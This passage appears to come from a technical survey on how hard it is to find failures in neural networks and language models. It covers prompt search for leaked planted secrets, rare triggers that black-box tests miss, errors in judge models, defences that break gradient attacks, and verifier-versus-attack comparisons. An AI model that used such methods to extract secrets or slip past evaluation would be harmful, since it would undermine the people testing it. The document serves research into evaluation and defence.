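| Feng and Stiller | Two, one head each | Logarithmic | Fixed template | NP-complete |
| Sälzer and colleagues | Four | Unrestricted | Limit spelled out | NP-complete |
| Sälzer and colleagues | Four | Logarithmic | Unlimited | Undecidable |
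| Bergsträßer and colleagues | No fixed number | Fixed | Unlimited | EXPSPACE-complete |

Logarithmic precision means that the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input or model size. The last three rows use hard attention, which ignores all but the highest-scoring tokens. Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for the softmax attention of ordinary language models. State space models, an alternative to transformers, follow a similar pattern. In *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, Alsmann and Lange (2025) find the problem undecidable in general and NP-complete when the instance includes a length limit written in unary, where a limit of *n* takes *n* symbols.

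Deployed models accept only a limited number of tokens, so the NP-complete cases matter most for red-teaming. If the evaluator may add only a fixed number of tokens to a given prompt, trying every combination takes polynomial time, but this is of little practical use because even three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 give $10^{15}$ combinations.

### Searching with queries alone

An evaluator who can only send prompts and read the outputs faces a separate limit, which comes from missing information rather than limited computing time. Suppose that exactly one of $N$ prompts causes a failure and nothing distinguishes it in advance. Each harmless output rules out only the prompt that produced it, so every strategy needs at least $(N+1)/2$ queries on average, whether or not P equals NP. For the $10^{100}$ prompts of 20 tokens, this bound is about $5\times10^{99}$ queries. Knowing that the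 model is small does not help, because a small network can compare the prompt with a stored password and fail only when they match.

If $w$ of the $N$ prompts fail, trying them in random order without repeats takes $(N+1)/(w+1)$ queries on average to find a failure. Feng and Stiller planted fictitious secrets in fine-tuned versions of two Qwen3 models and ran all 4,096 prompts from a fixed set for each of 48 secret–model pairs. In 30 pairs, at least one prompt leaked the secret. A random choice of 256 prompts would miss every leak in 41 per cent of these 30 pairs on average. Most of the misses come from the 13 pairs with at most seven leaking prompts. When only one prompt leaks, finding it with 95 per cent probability takes 3,892 random queries without repeats.

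They also tried a selection rule that favours prompts resembling those that have already leaked. With 256 queries, it found about 28 per cent of a pair's leaking prompts, compared with 6 per cent for random choice. It still missed every leak in about 43 per cent of the pairs, because it has no leaks to compare prompts with until it finds the first one.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves a related lower bound for evaluators who sample prompts at random, since a safe model and one with a rare trigger give identical outputs until the trigger appears.

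### What weights and gradients add

The query limit does not apply to an evaluator who has the weights, because the weights determine the model's output on every prompt. In the password example, the evaluator can read the password off them. The evaluator can also use the weights to compute gradients, which measure how the score responds to small changes in the vector that represents each token. One gradient calculation roughly ranks all 2 million ways to replace a single token in a 20-token prompt, and many automated attacks use such rankings to choose what to try next. The ranking is rough because replacing a token is not a small change.

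The problem remains NP-hard even when the evaluator has the model's weights, because the reductions already supply them. A fast algorithm can compute gradients from the weights, so the theorems cover every fast method that uses gradients. In the 3SAT construction, the evaluator can read the whole formula from the weights but still has to find a satisfying assignment. Yu and colleagues point out that their result concerns the best prompt overall. Gradient methods usually stop at a prompt that no small change improves, and the theorem does not limit how quickly they find one.

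### When the score is a probability

Language models usually draw each output token at random, so the failure score of a prompt is the probability $q$ of a harmful output. An evaluator with access to the model's token probabilities can compute the exact probability of one specified text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. But $q$ is the sum of such probabilities over a vast number of possible harmful texts.

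Feng and Stiller prove that deciding whether $q$ exceeds a fixed cutoff such as 1/2 is PP-complete, even for a single prompt. PP is the class of problems that can be expressed as deciding whether more than half of an exponentially large set of computations accept. Certifying that no prompt exceeds the cutoff is even harder, unless several complexity classes that most theorists believe are different turn out to be equal.

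These results depend on values of $q$ extremely close to the cutoff. Suppose instead that either some prompt has $q$ above $\tau+g$ or every prompt has $q$ at most $\tau-g$. Then $1/g^2$ samples (400 for $g=0.05$) are enough to check a given prompt with an error probability of at most $e^{-2}$, or about 14 per cent. Even with this gap, finding a prompt with $q$ above $\tau+g$ remains NP-hard.

Using too few samples also biases the search towards prompts that happen to fail unusually often during testing. If 1,000 prompts each fail 1 per cent of the time and the evaluator samples each one ten times, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one prompt fails twice or more, giving it an estimated failure rate of at least 20 per cent. Retesting the selected prompt with fresh samples removes this bias.

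Even without random sampling, the score can depend on how the prompts are batched. Feng and Stiller always took the most probable token and ran the prompts twice, once in batches of eight and once one at a time. Of the 2,658 cases that leaked in at least one run, 342 leaked in only one. One of the 48 pairs had a single leak in the batched run and none when the prompts ran one at a time.

### When the judge is wrong

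Evaluators who test thousands of prompts usually let another model judge the outputs, so the search maximises the judge's score instead of actual harm. If the judge's score were always within $\varepsilon$ of the correct score, the prompt with the highest judged score would be at most $2\varepsilon$ less harmful than the worst-case input. A low average error gives no such guarantee, because the search favours outputs that the judge overrates. For example, if a judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless outputs and its errors are independent, it has a 95 per cent chance of flagging at least one of 300 outputs from a model that never fails.

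*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines this effect in attacks on language models. Standard evaluations count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its outputs. For several attack methods, the success rate fell considerably when multiplied by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged outputs that are actually harmful. In one comparison, the method with the highest reported rate had the lowest rate after the correction. Collecting several flagged outputs for each harmful behaviour, instead of stopping at the first, made the evaluations more reliable.

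A judge can also miss failures. Feng and Stiller include the judge in their formal problem, so their hardness results apply to the judged score. In their experiments, an output counts as a leak only if it contains the exact 16-character secret, directly or in base64 encoding. A model that spelled the secret backwards would pass, and even a certified bound on the judged score would not rule out that leak.

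## Does hardness survive noise and limits on network shape?

The hardness proofs so far use contrived networks, with exact weights such as 1/3 and 2/3 and as many inputs, units and layers as the formula requires. A small random error in every weight might destroy the structure that makes the search hard, and a limit on the number of inputs or units might make the network too small to contain it. Either effect would help evaluators, because trained weights are never so exact and engineers choose a network's shape.

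### Smoothed analysis

Linear programming is the best-known case in which noise removes hardness. The simplex method solves a linear program by moving from corner to corner of the set of allowed solutions. It is fast in practice, but on some contrived programs it takes exponentially many steps. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained the difference in 2004 with smoothed analysis, in which an adversary chooses the worst possible program, small random noise changes its numbers, and the running time is averaged over the noise. By this measure, a version of the simplex method takes polynomial time, because the bad programs depend on precise numbers that the noise changes.

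Soltanalian asked whether noise also makes exact verification of ReLU networks fast. In his model, an adversary chooses a network with weights and biases between −1 and 1. Each weight and bias then receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, is clipped to the range from −2 to 2, and is rounded to a fixed number of binary digits. The allowed inputs and the failure threshold stay the same. The verifier must always give the right answer for the noisy network, but it may occasionally be slow because only its expected running time counts.

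His theorem sets the noise level at $\sigma=2^{-11}$, or about 0.0005. If an exact verifier had polynomial expected running time at this noise level for every base network, then fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP (NP ⊆ BPP). This holds even for networks with one hidden layer.

### Why the noise rarely changes the answer

The proof starts from the clause networks with Håstad's gap. In the 600-clause example, the failure threshold of 190 has a margin of 10 on each side, or $m/60$ for $m$ clauses. Noise can change the answer only if it moves some input's score by at least this margin.

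We can bound the movement by adding up the largest effect each error could have. The inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the noisy output weights between −2 and 2, so an error of size $e$ in a hidden unit's weight or bias changes the score by at most $2e$. An error of size $e$ in an output weight changes it by at most $e$ times the unit's largest output, which is 1/2 for a literal unit and 2/3 for an overflow unit. These factors add up to at most 133/6, or about 22, per clause. A Gaussian error averages about $0.8\sigma$ in size, so the bound on the total movement averages about $18\sigma$ per clause. For 600 clauses and $\sigma=2^{-11}$, the average bound is 5.2, roughly half the margin.

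The bound also stays close to its average because it is a sum of more than 8,000 independent errors. Soltanalian's proof uses loose estimates at several points and still shows that the answer changes with probability at most $e^{-m/8}$, which is about $3\times10^{-33}$ for 600 clauses.

A fast verifier would therefore solve 3SAT. We would translate the formula into one with Håstad's gap, build the network, add the noise ourselves and run the verifier, stopping it after 100 times its expected running time. It would exceed that limit at most 1 per cent of the time. A computer can only approximate Gaussian noise, and the approximation would cause errors at most another 1 per cent of the time. The procedure would be right at least 97 per cent of the time.

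The same calculation shows that the maximum is hard to approximate. When noise moves the scores by about 5.2, the noisy network's highest score is either above 194 or below 186. So unless NP ⊆ BPP, no algorithm with polynomial expected running time can guarantee more than about 96 per cent of the maximum on every network with this much noise. With less noise and a smaller $\varepsilon$ in Håstad's theorem, this limit approaches 7/8.

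### Extensive and constant gaps

The argument works at a fixed noise level because the gap grows in proportion to the number of clauses. The bound on the total movement grows at the same rate, so a larger network is no more fragile than a small one. By contrast, the gap from ordinary NP-hardness is 1/3 whatever the size of the formula, which leaves a margin of 1/6. With 600 clauses, the average movement bound of 5.2 is 31 times that margin.

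Soltanalian compares the two kinds of gap using the two eight-clause blocks from the earlier example, one satisfiable and one not. In the extensive family, all $q$ blocks are the same kind, so the margin is $q/6$. In the one-defect family, only one block differs between the yes and no cases, so the margin stays at 1/6 while the number of noisy weights grows with $q$. For each family, he measures the noise level at which the movement bound stays within the margin half the time.

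| Number of blocks | Tolerated noise, extensive gap | Tolerated noise, one defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00115 | 0.00115 |
| 128 | 0.00113 | 0.0000085 |

With 128 times as many blocks, the tolerated noise hardly changes in the extensive family but falls by a factor of 136 in the other. The movement bound assumes that all errors push the score in the same direction. In practice many cancel, so the actual answers survive more noise than the table suggests.

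A constant gap proves hardness when $\sigma$ shrinks in proportion to $1/m$. This is enough to rule out a verifier whose expected running time, at every noise level, is polynomial in both the network's size and $1/\sigma$. But a constant gap cannot prove hardness at a fixed level such as $2^{-11}$. That requires a gap that grows with $m$ as fast as the effect of the noise does, which the PCP theorem and Håstad's sharpening of it provide.

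The value $2^{-11}$ comes from the proof technique and may be far below the noise level these networks can withstand. Soltanalian tested this by computing the exact maxima of 300 noisy blocks of each kind and combining them at random. At $\sigma=0.042$, about 86 times the theorem's level, the answer survived in 69.5 per cent of cases for one block and 99.1 per cent for 128 blocks. At $\sigma=0.063$, adding blocks no longer brought the survival rate close to 100 per cent, because the noise biased the maxima in one direction. Separate blocks are easy to maximise one at a time, so the experiment tests whether the gap survives noise and gives no evidence about running time.

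The theorem rules out imprecise weights as an explanation of why trained networks might be easier to verify than constructed ones. It does not establish whether training produces networks anywhere near the constructed ones, because the adversary still chooses the network before the noise is added.

Errors in the weights can also make verification harder. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) lets each weight vary within a small interval and considers whether any choice of weights and input causes a failure. This question arises when radiation, an attacker or analogue hardware may alter a stored model. This problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP and possibly harder. The result holds even for networks without ReLUs, which are easy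 to verify when the weights are fixed. Verification becomes hard because unknown weights multiply unknown values from the previous layer.

### Networks with few inputs

The clause networks need one input per variable, so limiting the number of inputs rules out large formulas. This limit also makes verification faster, because a few inputs cannot produce every pattern of on and off units.

Suppose a network has $d$ inputs and one hidden layer of $n$ units. Each unit switches on or off along a flat boundary in the input space (a line if $d=2$, a plane if $d=3$). The boundaries cut the space into at most about $n^d$ regions, and the network is linear within each one. An algorithm can list the regions and maximise the score in each by linear programming. With 100 units and two inputs, there are at most 5,051 regions, far fewer than the $2^{100}$ ways to set each unit on or off.

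The first layer is linear inside each of these regions, so a second hidden layer cuts each region again along flat boundaries. Froese and colleagues show that for $\ell$ layers, counting the output layer, this enumeration takes about $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ steps, times a polynomial in the size of the network.

| Inputs | Hidden layers of 100 units | Most regions possible |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5,051 |
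| 2 | 2 | about 26 million |
| 10 | 1 | about $2\times10^{13}$ |
| 784 | 1 | $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$ |

The last row has as many inputs as a small digit image has pixels. When a network has at least as many inputs as units, every pattern may occur, so the enumeration saves no work.

For any fixed $d$ and $\ell$ this is polynomial time, but the exponent grows with $d$. Parameterised complexity theory studies when this growth can be avoided. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time $f(d)\cdot N^c$, where $N$ is the instance size, $f$ is any function and the exponent $c$ does not depend on $d$. For example, with $N=1{,}000$ and $d=10$, $2^d N^2$ is about a billion, whereas $N^d$ is $10^{30}$.

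The standard evidence against such an algorithm is W[1]-hardness, just as NP-hardness is the standard evidence against a polynomial-time algorithm. Finding $k$ mutual friends among $N$ users is W[1]-hard in the parameter $k$, and most theorists believe that every algorithm for it has a running time whose exponent grows with $k$. To transfer this hardness, a reduction must keep the new parameter small whenever the old one is. The clique network of Froese and colleagues meets this condition because it has one input for each of the $k$ friends. A search for ten mutual friends among a million users produces a network with ten inputs, however many friendships there are.

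Verification is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, even with one hidden layer, and so is approximating the maximum within any factor. Each additional hidden layer moves the problem up one level in a hierarchy of classes, W[1], W[2] and so on, which theorists believe get steadily harder.

Froese and colleagues also proved that the enumeration is essentially optimal if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. For a fixed number of layers, no algorithm could then have an exponent that grows more slowly than $d$. The 3SAT algorithm that OpenAI released in October 2026, described in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation*, refutes the hypothesis, so the proof no longer establishes this lower bound, although the bound may still be true. W[1]-hardness does not depend on the hypothesis, but it is a weaker limit. It makes an exponent independent of $d$ unlikely but allows one such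 as $\sqrt d$.

Soltanalian's noise argument does not extend to the clique networks. Their gap is 1 no matter how many units they have, and their inputs can be as large as the cube of the number of nodes, which magnifies any error in a weight.

### A single input and many layers

If the number of layers is unlimited, even one input is enough for NP-hardness. The reduction by Froese and colleagues encodes several choices as the digits of one number. For example, with ten variables numbered 0 to 9, the input 273 represents choosing variables 2, 7 and 3.

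The first hidden layer computes the leading digit with nine step functions, each made of two ReLUs. The step for 200 is 0 up to 199.5, rises to 1 at 200 and stays there. At 273, the steps for 100 and 200 equal 1 and the other seven equal 0, so their sum is 2. The next layer subtracts 200 and finds the 7 in the remaining 73 the same way. After one layer per digit, the rest of the network checks whether setting the chosen variables to true satisfies a formula. Approximating the maximum of such a network within any factor is also NP-hard.

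The enumeration is consistent with this result. A network with one input and one hidden layer of 100 units has at most 101 intervals to check, but with ten such layers the bound rises to about $10^{20}$.

### Narrow networks

These single-input networks have many units in each layer, so the remaining way to limit their shape is to limit width, the number of units per hidden layer. At width 1, verification is easy. Each layer applies a function that either never falls or never rises, so the same is true of the network's output as the input grows. Bournez and colleagues show that a width-1 network with $L$ hidden layers has at most $2L+2$ linear pieces, which an algorithm can compute one layer at a time.

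At width 4, verification is NP-complete even when the input is a single number between 0 and 1. The construction, from October 2026, stores an assignment in the base-4 digits of that number, with 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, if $y_1$ is true and $y_2$ is false, the input is $1/4+3/16=7/16$.

The digits 0 and 2 are left out because ReLU networks compute continuous functions. In binary, numbers just below 1/2 start with the digit 0 and 1/2 itself starts with 1, so reading the first digit would require a jump. With the digits 1 and 3, valid inputs lie between 1/4 and 1/2 or between 3/4 and 1. The network can output 1 on the lower interval and 3 on the upper one, and increase linearly across the gap between them.

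The network checks one clause at a time. It starts a clause by writing the digit 3 at the front of a second number, which moves the digits for earlier clauses one place to the right. Then it reads the assignment digit by digit and changes the 3 to 0 if it finds a true literal. For example, with the shortened clauses $y_1\lor\lnot y_2$ and $\lnot y_1\lor y_2$, the input 7/16 makes only the first true, so the second number ends as 0.30 in base 4, or 3/4. A final stage counts the 3s to get the number of false clauses.

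This takes three units per layer: one for the assignment, one for the clause digits and one for intermediate results. A fourth unit handles inputs that are not valid encodings. A small subnetwork strips the leading digit if it is 1 or 3 and otherwise returns 1 to mark an error. After $n$ repetitions, its output is zero only at valid encodings and at some points very close to shorter encodings. A further stage completes these into valid encodings. The fourth unit carries the error to the end of the network, where it adds to the count of false clauses.

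| Width | Inputs restricted to valid encodings | Any input from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| 2 | Open | Open |
| 3 | NP-complete | Open |
| 4 or more | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Håstad's gap remains after the packing. The network outputs the number of false clauses, so the search here is for the lowest output. If every error counts $m$ times, the minimum in Håstad's gap problem is 0 for satisfiable formulas and at least about $m/8$ for the others. With 600 clauses, the minimum is either 0 or at least about 75, so if P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee an additive error below about 37.

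This gap is extensive but offers little protection against noise. Reading each digit multiplies earlier errors by about 4, so the output can be exponentially sensitive to a change in the weights or the input. For a formula with three clauses and four variables, the construction uses intervals of width $4^{-46}$, or about $2\times10^{-28}$. The usual 64-bit number format holds only about 26 base-4 digits, so a single input could not hold an assignment of 100 variables. The result shows that a narrow shape does not make exact verification easy, but it leaves open whether verifying narrow networks remains hard at realistic precision.

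### Repeating a narrow network

Some systems apply the same network repeatedly, using each output as the next input. A neural controller that steers a machine step by step works similarly. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study ReLU networks of width 4 that map four numbers to four numbers. They ask whether any starting point in a given region reaches a target region within $T$ steps.

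As with prompts, the difficulty depends on how the limit $T$ is written. The problem is NP-complete if $T$ is written as a row of marks and NEXPTIME-complete if it is written as an ordinary number. Without a limit, it is undecidable. The proof stores the memory of an arbitrary computer program in base-4 digits, and each pass through the network carries out part of one of the program's steps. One of the four numbers records whether the network has read an invalid digit, so a starting point that encodes nothing cannot count as a success. In each of the three cases, estimating the worst output to within an additive error below 1/4 is just as hard.

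Verification is still NP-complete when smooth activation functions such as tanh or the sigmoid replace the ReLUs. This holds for networks two units wider, in a version of the problem that allows a small tolerance around the target region.

These constructions stretch distances, because shifting the memory by one digit multiplies a number by 4. Some designs prevent stretching by ensuring that two inputs never move further apart from one step to the next. Bournez and colleagues believe this restriction would rule out the NEXPTIME-complete and undecidable cases, but they have no proof.

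### Restrictions that make the search easier

A monotone network is the simplest case. If raising an input never lowers the failure score, the worst-case input in a box sets every input to its highest allowed value, and one evaluation finds the maximum. The design has to guarantee monotonicity, because checking whether an existing ReLU network is monotone is co-NP-complete, according to Wurm. Non-negative weights in every layer guarantee it, but in a ReLU network they also make the function convex, which excludes many monotone functions. Monotonicity doesn't make every search easy, since the set-cover networks are monotone and their minimum distortion is still hard to approximate.

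In an input-convex network, all weights after the first layer are non-negative. Linear programming finds the lowest output of such a network quickly, but finding the highest can be as hard as finding a maximum cut, because the unweighted cut networks are input-convex. The restriction therefore suits a model whose output is a safety margin that must not fall below zero. But the failing inputs of such a model always form a single convex region, so it cannot represent a task with two separate kinds of dangerous input. Froese and colleagues show that checking whether a trained network is convex is easy with one hidden layer and hard with two or more.

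For exact tools, the most important restriction is a small number of undecided units. For a given set of allowed inputs, simple bounds often prove that a unit is always on or always off. If $k$ units remain undecided, an exact tool has to solve at most $2^k$ linear programs, one for each on/off pattern. With twenty undecided units, that is at most about a million linear programs, however many decided units the network has.

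Shrinking the allowed region usually reduces the number of undecided units. In a clause network with 600 clauses, all 2,400 units are undecided over the full range of inputs. If the inputs may move by at most 0.1 from a random assignment of 0s and 1s, the only undecided units are the overflow units of clauses with exactly one true literal, about 225 on average.

A single linear program can find the maximum score within this region, so there is no need to try all $2^{225}$ patterns, which would still be infeasible. This works because overflow units only subtract from the score, which makes the score concave within the region. The number of undecided units can therefore greatly overstate the difficulty.

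However, the result covers only the small region. To find the worst case over all inputs, an evaluator would have to repeat the calculation around each of the $2^n$ assignments. A small region also does not always make the problem easier. The weighted cut networks stay hard in every region around the origin, because all their units switch at the origin and so remain undecided.

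## Random and trained networks compared with constructed ones

In all the hardness proofs so far, an adversary chooses the network, even when random noise then changes its weights. Developers instead start from random weights and adjust them until the network fits its training data, without trying to make it hard to search. An evaluator therefore needs to know whether networks produced this way are as hard to search as the constructed ones.

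### What the theorems quantify over

A typical theorem from the earlier sections shows that if P ≠ NP, then every fast algorithm misses a given approximation factor on some network, which may depend on the algorithm. No single network can be hard for every fast algorithm, because for any given network there is a program that just prints its worst-case input. That program is fast and exact, even if nobody knows which program it is. Inapproximability is therefore a property of families of networks, and no theorem of this type can show that one particular model is hard to search.

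The theorems also don't show how common the hard networks are. Each fast algorithm must fail on infinitely many networks, because adding a table of correct answers to the algorithm would fix any finite number of failures. But these networks could be a vanishing share of the total. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, note that their hardness proof for attacks on ReLU classifiers uses whatever networks the reduction requires, even if they are unlikely to arise in practice. A theorem about typical networks would need assumptions about the training data, and they consider such proofs very difficult outside special cases.

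The theorems also do not specify the network size at which the difficulty begins. For example, an algorithm that takes $2^{n/10^{12}}$ steps on a network with $n$ weights does not run in polynomial time, but it would be fast on every network in use today.

A program with the answer built in is useless to an evaluator who does not already know the answer. Evaluators want a method that they can choose now and apply to next year's models, so it must work on a family of networks. This answers the objection about fixed models, but the theorems' implications then depend on the family. The theorems rule out a guarantee that covers all ReLU networks, but they extend to the networks that training produces only if those include enough of the hard ones, which nobody has established.

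An evaluator can also construct a family of hard instances from prompts to an ordinary trained language model, if the model is capable enough. Suppose the model reliably checks whether an assignment satisfies a formula. The evaluator fixes the first part of the prompt, which contains a long 3SAT formula and an instruction to print a certain text only if the assignment that follows satisfies it. Finding a continuation that produces the text is then as hard as finding a satisfying assignment, unless the model's mistakes offer an easier way.

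### Gradient steps on random networks

Random networks are a natural family to start with, since training begins from one. Several theorems show that gradient steps find failures almost immediately in networks with independent random weights and no biases. A failure here is a small change to the input that flips the sign of the output.

In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) studied random networks with a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before. For any non-zero input $x$ with $d$ coordinates, following the gradient for a distance of about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ flips the sign of the output with a probability that approaches 1 as $d$ grows. With 10,000 coordinates, that distance is about 1 per cent of the length of $x$.

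*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proved that one gradient step of about this size is enough to find adversarial examples for random networks with one hidden layer. For ReLU networks, the result requires the hidden layer to be somewhat wider than the input, but not exponentially wide. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to any fixed number of layers, as long as no layer is exponentially wider than another.

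A linear function shows why such small changes are enough. Let $x$ have 10,000 coordinates of size 1, so that its length is 100, and let each weight be 0.01 or −0.01 at random. The score is a sum of 10,000 terms of size 0.01 that mostly cancel, so it is typically about 1 in size. But if we change every coordinate by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, the effects add up, and the score rises by $10{,}000\times0.01\times0.01=1$. This change has length 1, only a hundredth of the length of $x$. In high dimension, the output of a random linear function is typically small compared with the length of its gradient times the length of its input.

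Random ReLU networks are nearly linear over such short distances. In a network with one hidden layer and no biases, each unit switches on or off at a random plane through the origin. As in the Goemans–Williamson algorithm, the plane separates two inputs with probability $\theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Moving an input of length 100 sideways by 1 turns it by about 0.01 radians, so only about 0.3 per cent of the units switch and the gradient hardly changes. The full proofs are longer because the direction of the step depends on the weights, so the bound must hold for all nearby inputs at once.

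Depth weakens the effect, and the constants in the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues grow exponentially with the number of layers. Bartlett and colleagues also show that if the depth grows as a suitable polynomial in $d$, a random network computes an almost constant function, with no sign change to find. At moderate depth, experiments agree with the theorems. Bubeck and colleagues found that with more than 50 input dimensions and 50 hidden units, a gradient step flipped the sign for all the inputs they sampled. The same happened at larger sizes in networks with up to six hidden layers.

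These theorems don't guarantee that the failure found is the worst one, but near-linearity does limit how small the minimum distortion can be. If the gradient hardly changes in the neighbourhood, no other direction can lower the score much faster, so the nearest failure is not much closer than the one along the gradient. For a typical input to such a network, gradient search therefore approximates the Euclidean minimum distortion to within a factor close to 1, whereas for general networks no fast algorithm can guarantee an approximation to within even an exponentially large factor.

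Finding the highest score over a large region may be much harder. Bubeck and colleagues expect that the function may be very complicated over distances comparable to the length of $x$. For certain polynomial activation functions and unlimited width, the function becomes a spin glass, a type of random function from physics that can have very many separate peaks.

The thresholded clause networks from earlier are very different from random networks. Their last ReLU is off at every input that does not round to a satisfying assignment, so the gradient at those inputs is zero and cannot guide the search.

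It is less clear how far the theorems apply to trained networks. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones, using images scaled so that $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ was 1. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found a failure within a few units of the original. This fits the theory, but Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay close to linear.

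### Attacks compared with the exact optimum

On networks small enough to compute the exact worst case, an attack can be tested directly by comparing its results with that worst case. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, were the first to determine exactly how many test images of handwritten digits have a failure within a given distance. They compared this number with the number of images for which projected gradient descent (PGD) finds a failure. PGD takes repeated gradient steps and moves back into the allowed region whenever a step leaves it.

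The table shows four networks with the same architecture, each trained to withstand changes up to the size in the first column. Pixel values range from 0 to 1.

| Largest change per pixel | Mislabelled without any change | PGD finds a failure | A failure exists | Share of failures PGD misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
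| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The last column excludes images that the network mislabels even without any change, because finding those takes no search. On the last network, PGD missed more than two in five of the remaining failures. Most misses occurred where the nearest failure was close to the limit. Tjeng and colleagues gave PGD one random starting point per image in their analysis of these misses, so restarts would probably have found some of the failures it missed.

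Marro and Lombardi compared distances instead. They ran seven attacks on about 2,250 images each of digits and small colour photographs, and kept the nearest failure that any attack found. They then computed the exact minimum distortion on 18 small networks with 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. On average, the attacks overestimated this minimum by 4.1 per cent for digits and 2.2 per cent for photographs. A version of the attacks that used less computation did about as well and took about eight hours on one desktop computer, whereas the full comparison with the exact solver took some 45,000 core-hours.

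These averages are far better than any factor a fast algorithm could guarantee for general networks. But they exclude the cases where the solver did not find the exact optimum, which were 12 per cent for digits and 16 per cent for photographs. If the attacks overshot by 50 per cent in the excluded digit cases, for example, the average overshoot for all digits would be about 10 per cent instead of 4.

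*Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022) found larger errors. It starts from the distance found by AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, and uses an exact verifier to look for closer failures. The verifier found one in 53 per cent of 120 digit cases. Where it did, the distance fell by 26 per cent on average, so AutoAttack's distance was typically about 1.36 times the verifier's, and about 2.4 times in the worst case. The true errors may be larger, because the search stopped after 30 minutes even if it had not ruled out a closer failure. The attacks and networks differed from Marro and Lombardi's, which may explain the different results.

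The exact optimum is often unknown for larger networks, so attacks have to be compared with certified bounds instead. Even the organisers of the main verification contest generally do not know the correct answers in advance (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). On digit classifiers with ordinary or adversarial training, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports certified distances 1.5 to 5 times smaller than those PGD found. Since attacks come fairly close to the optimum on small networks, loose certificates probably account for most of this gap. The gap was similar on untrained random networks, so a network can be easy to attack and still hard to certify with such bounds.

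Nobody can make the same comparison for a language model over all 20-token prompts. The nearest equivalent is to test every prompt in a small set, such as the 4,096 that Feng and Stiller ran.

### Gradients that mislead the search

A gradient search can fail for reasons much simpler than computational hardness. In the two-unit network $s=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$ from the first section, the gradient at (0.6, 0.2) points towards higher $x_1$ and lower $x_2$, which leads straight to the worst-case input (1, 0). If the model first rounds each input to the nearest tenth, small changes around (0.6, 0.2) no longer affect the score, so the gradient is zero and the search does not move. The worst-case input is still (1, 0), with the same score of 2, and an evaluator who ignores the rounding when computing the gradient finds it immediately.

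Several published defences worked in much the same way, often without their designers realising it. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on gradients that were useless for search. Their adapted attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. They replaced steps that had no useful gradient with smooth approximations, and when a defence randomised the input, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

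Some attacks avoid the problem by not following the output's gradient. In *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, Croce and Hein (2018) optimise directly over the regions on which a ReLU network is linear. In 17 of 18 experiments, they found failures closer to the original input than those found by the attack then considered best, by up to 9 per cent. A failed gradient search is therefore weak evidence of either computational hardness or safety, because another fast method may succeed.

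### The comparison with SAT solvers

SAT solvers, programs that look for an assignment satisfying a logical formula, are the best-known success on an NP-hard problem. Engineers use them to check chip designs and software, and they can often solve formulas with millions of variables. Yet the same solvers can fail on small formulas built to be hard. A standard example encodes the claim that $n+1$ pigeons fit into $n$ holes with at most one per hole. This is obviously impossible, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that refuting the formula takes exponentially many steps in resolution, the proof system that standard solvers rely on.

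Results from the exact verifier of Tjeng and colleagues show a similar contrast between worst and typical cases. It branches on undecided units and solves one linear program at each step of the search. The table gives results per image for digit classifiers, with changes of up to 0.1 allowed.

| Training | ReLUs | Undecided, mean | Linear programs, median | Linear programs, mean | Linear programs, maximum |
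|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, linear bound | 4,804 | 121 | 0 | 1.9 | 1,387 |
| Adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 0 | 750 | 50,360 |
| Certified, semidefinite bound | 500 | 298 | 39 | 4,641 | 29,887 |

With 121 undecided units, there are up to $2^{121}$ on/off patterns to check, but the solver needed only about two linear programs on average. For most images it needed none, because the bounds it computed beforehand settled the answer. The first two networks have the same architecture, but the second took almost 40 times as long per image. The smallest network was the hardest, with the solver reaching its 20-minute limit on 16 per cent of the images. How a network was trained can therefore affect solving time more than its size does, just as a formula's structure can matter more to a SAT solver than its length.

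The comparison supports exact verifiers more than it supports attacks. A SAT solver that finishes has either found a satisfying assignment or proved that none exists, but an attack that finds no failure does not rule out failures on inputs it did not try.

The instances also arise differently. Developers who train a model against an attack may unintentionally change the model until the attack stops finding failures that are still there. Chip designers do not revise their designs this way against a solver.

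### Training against the failures that a search finds

In adversarial training, an attack looks for failures near each training example, and the training then corrects the model's answers there. The failures that remain are therefore more likely to be ones that the attack tends to miss.

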